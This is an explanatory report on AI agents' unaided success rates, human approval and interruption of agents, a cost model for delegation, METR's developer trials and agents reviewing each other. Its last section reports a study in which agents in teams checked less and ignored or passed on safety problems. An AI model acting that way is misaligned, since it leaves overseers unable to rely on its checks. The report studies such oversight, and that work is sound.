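An error that gets past the first check can take more work to repair. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

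### How much agents finish without help

OpenAI has published some of the most useful figures on unaided work, because they cover tasks that its own researchers gave to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) appeared in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates from it:

| Time a person would need | Completed without help in March | Completed without help in October |
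|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users.

OpenAI cautions that better agents may not explain the whole improvement, because researchers may also have changed what they delegate. For example, researchers might learn that agents are good at monitoring but bad at work on serving code. If they then delegate more monitoring and less work on serving code, the average success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

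Agents also finish many tasks with human help, which the percentages above exclude. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An agent classified the results, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The finding suggests that agents with a fairly low rate of unaided success can have a much higher overall success rate when people help.

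For example, if agents complete 35% of tasks alone and another 35% with help, people get a usable result on 70%. This is only an illustration, because the 35% comes from a later period and OpenAI has since changed its method.

People also still do most of the high-level planning, and very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was planning of this kind. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". But this division of work may be changing. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent helped generate key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

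According to Google DeepMind figures reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI writes most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That figure counts one short comment the same as rewriting half the change.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how independently it works. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* puts that share at 75% of new code across Google, but human developers review that code.

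Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. The estimate weights tasks by how long they take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Readers can't use these figures to rank the three companies, because OpenAI counts delegated tasks, Google DeepMind counts code changes, and Anthropic estimates a share of all research work, including work that nobody gave to an agent. The companies also build the agents they measure, and their staff are unusually good at using them.

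### How users approve and interrupt agents

The most detailed figures for a wider group of users come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users must approve each action Claude Code takes. They can turn this requirement off, and they can interrupt Claude Code at any time.

New users let Claude Code run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

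Experienced users interrupt agents at nearly twice the rate of new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve actions one by one and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says experienced users don't intervene much more often, which is also fair, because they still leave more than nine in ten turns alone.

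Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns:

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
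| It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| They had changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

About a fifth of the interruptions would have happened even with a perfect agent, because people had changed their minds, had enough help or wanted to take over. Missing context was the most common reason, which fits the evidence that agents often guess when a request leaves something out.

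Claude Code's questions are encouraging, since agents in HiL-Bench rarely asked about all the gaps in a task. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The exact percentages are also uncertain because Claude sorted the reasons into categories.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

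Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the agents' actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. It may be lower for complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. If each approval takes ten seconds, a run with 100 actions needs about 17 minutes of a person's attention.

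### When delegation saves time

A simple model shows how reliable an agent has to be before it is worth using. Suppose a person spends time *r* writing the request and time *c* checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the person notices and does the whole job in the time it would have taken anyway, *T*. Delegation saves time on average if

$$r + c + (1-p)T < T$$

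which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{r+c}{T}$$

The success rate has to exceed the time spent on requesting and checking, as a share of the time needed to do the job. Consider a four-hour task with a request that takes 15 minutes to write. The last column uses OpenAI's 46% as an example:

| Time to check | Success rate needed | Average result at 46% success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 19% | Saves 65 minutes |
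| 1 hour | 31% | Saves 35 minutes |
| 2 hours | 56% | Loses 25 minutes |

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore save time if its work is quick to check, but it wastes time if checking takes two hours. This helps explain why agents are so useful for code with good tests, since the tests do much of the checking.

The kind of work matters just as much. OpenAI's success rate for monitoring is 79%, so a person could spend more than three hours writing the request and checking the result of a four-hour task and still save time. For serving code, the success rate is 25%, which lowers the limit to one hour.

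Delegation also saves less time for someone who is good at the job. If an expert can do the task in one hour instead of four, the agent must succeed 75% of the time, rather than 19%, to make up for the same 15-minute request and 30-minute check. A beginner could save more time but may need longer to check the work, or may be unable to check it.

The model overestimates the time lost to failures that people can repair. If repair takes a third of the time needed to do the job, a person can fix a failed four-hour task in 80 minutes instead of spending 240 minutes redoing it. With 15 minutes for the request and two hours for checking, the total is 3 hours 35 minutes, so delegation saves 25 minutes even if the agent's first version is never good enough. But some work takes longer to repair than to redo, especially if the agent chose a bad structure.

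The model also leaves out the agent's own working time, because people can do something else while they wait. In October, for example, OpenAI's researchers ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of the researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. If each agent workday took an hour to check, a researcher would spend 5.7 hours a day checking. Running more agents would then save no time unless the results became easier to check.

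Agents cost money too. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but another company would have to weigh that kind of bill against the value of the time saved.

### Errors that the check misses

The model so far assumes that the person catches every failure. Suppose instead that the check misses a share *m* of them, and that each missed failure eventually costs *H* hours, including the time to put it right. Delegation then saves time if

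$$p > 1 - \frac{T - r - c}{(1-m)T + mH}$$

For the four-hour task with a 15-minute request, these are the success rates an agent would need:

| Cost of a missed failure | 30-minute check that misses 20% of failures | 2-hour check that misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 19% | 56% |
| 10 hours | 38% | 59% |
| 40 hours | 71% | 70% |
| 400 hours | 96% | 93% |

The quick check is clearly better when a missed failure would lose the user little more time than redoing the job. The two checks are about equal when the loss is 40 hours, and the slow check is better when it is larger. A glance is enough for a restaurant recommendation, but an agent that succeeds 70% of the time may not be worth using for a tax return with either check.

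The shares of missed failures in this example are invented, and few people know what share they miss. That share could also rise as an agent becomes more reliable, because people read carefully when most results are bad but may start to skim after 50 good ones in a row. It would help if agents could flag which results to check, but most agents' stated confidence is a poor guide.

The formula leaves out the mistakes people make. If an employee working alone would also occasionally make a 40-hour error, the agent's required success rate is lower than the rate in the table.

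### METR's trials with developers

People could use this model to decide what to delegate, but a well-known experiment suggests that they are bad at estimating the numbers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 developers and 246 tasks from mature open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years.

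The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. AI increased it by 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had made them faster.

The trial is poor evidence of how agents affect productivity in late 2026, because the models are now very old and the developers knew their projects so well that they were unusually hard to help. But the developers' misjudgment is still relevant. They could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, so they presumably used it because they expected it to help.

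METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and METR again decided at random which tasks allowed AI. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
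| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both estimates in the follow-up point to a speedup, but neither rules out a slowdown. METR also considers them unreliable, mainly because developers' reluctance to work without AI undermined the experiment. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

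Both problems removed the developers and tasks that would probably have benefited most from AI, so the true speedup was likely larger than the estimates. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI.

Other problems make the results harder to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some also said the quality of their work differed depending on whether AI was allowed, so tasks finished faster weren't always done equally well.

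*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers could have changed the result. Its author chose assumptions that favored a large effect and got a speedup of about 20%. The author doesn't present this as a best guess, and the estimate doesn't rule out larger gains, because nobody has data on the tasks that developers kept out of the study.

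METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that seems right. The size of the speedup is unknown, and it could be much larger with the agents of late 2026. Developers' enthusiasm is some evidence of a benefit, but participants in the first trial were enthusiastic too.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone. Someone reviews an assisting agent's work before it has any effect, so inconsistent results are a manageable nuisance. If an agent acts alone, its mistakes reach customers or databases directly, so it has to be reliable before anyone can responsibly use it.

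This distinction explains why so many people use agents that often fail. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, people who used Claude Code spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. A developer who sees that an agent's bug fix doesn't work can try again after losing a few minutes, but an airline whose agent wrongly refuses a refund can lose a customer or a court case.

The two uses also need different measures of success. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits an assistant whose user can pick out the good attempt, while pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, suits an agent that acts alone. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on pass@k than on pass^k in ShellBench, so the same agent can be a very good assistant but a poor replacement for a clerk.

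Most agents still work in settings where people can undo mistakes. In Anthropic's data on agents built by other companies, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all actions, and only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible. These figures are from early 2026, and the share of riskier work may have grown since.

Many jobs combine both uses. The Rundown AI describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The agent worked alone on the steps that were easy to reverse and left the decision that could affect others to a person. This takes much less time than approving every action, but the engineer needs enough information to reject a bad repair.

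A person's approval is useful only if they do some checking. If an engineer approves every repair without reading it, the agent is in effect acting alone, even if the company's procedures require human approval.

### Whether agents can check each other

If checking limits delegation, the obvious solution is to have other agents do it. They already do some of this work well. Monitoring a training run, which is a kind of checking, has the higher of the two success rates that OpenAI gave by type of task. Reviewing agents also helped with the Bun port and with the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

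But adding agents can make a team less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also affects groups of people. Agents in teams checked less, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it or passed it on.

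| Arrangement | Did it reliably help? |
|---|---|
| A group chat for the agents | No |
| Having the agents criticize each other's work | No |
| Naming one agent as safety lead | Yes |
| Having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification | Yes |

The arrangements that worked made it clear who was responsible or what the team had to do. A group chat gives agents a place to report a problem but doesn't make it anyone's job. The study is about safety, so it doesn't show that a named reviewer would also catch more wrong totals or missing files, though clear responsibility would probably help there too.

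Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through if neither takes full responsibility for catching them. If one careful reviewer misses 20% of errors, two equally careful reviewers who work independently will both miss only 4%. But if each relies on the other and misses half, 25% of the errors get past both.

It is also hard to make reviewers independent. Two copies of the same model are likely to misread the same ambiguous sentence, and Humanity's First Exam showed that even different models share weaknesses. If two reviewers always miss the same 20% of errors, the second catches nothing that the first missed.

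A reviewing agent relies less on its own judgment when it can run a test or compare the result with the original records. These checks work for a bug fix or a list of receipts but are much harder for a 3D model or a floor plan. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. If a client had used that judge to decide what to pay for, people would have rejected roughly two in three of the projects it accepted.
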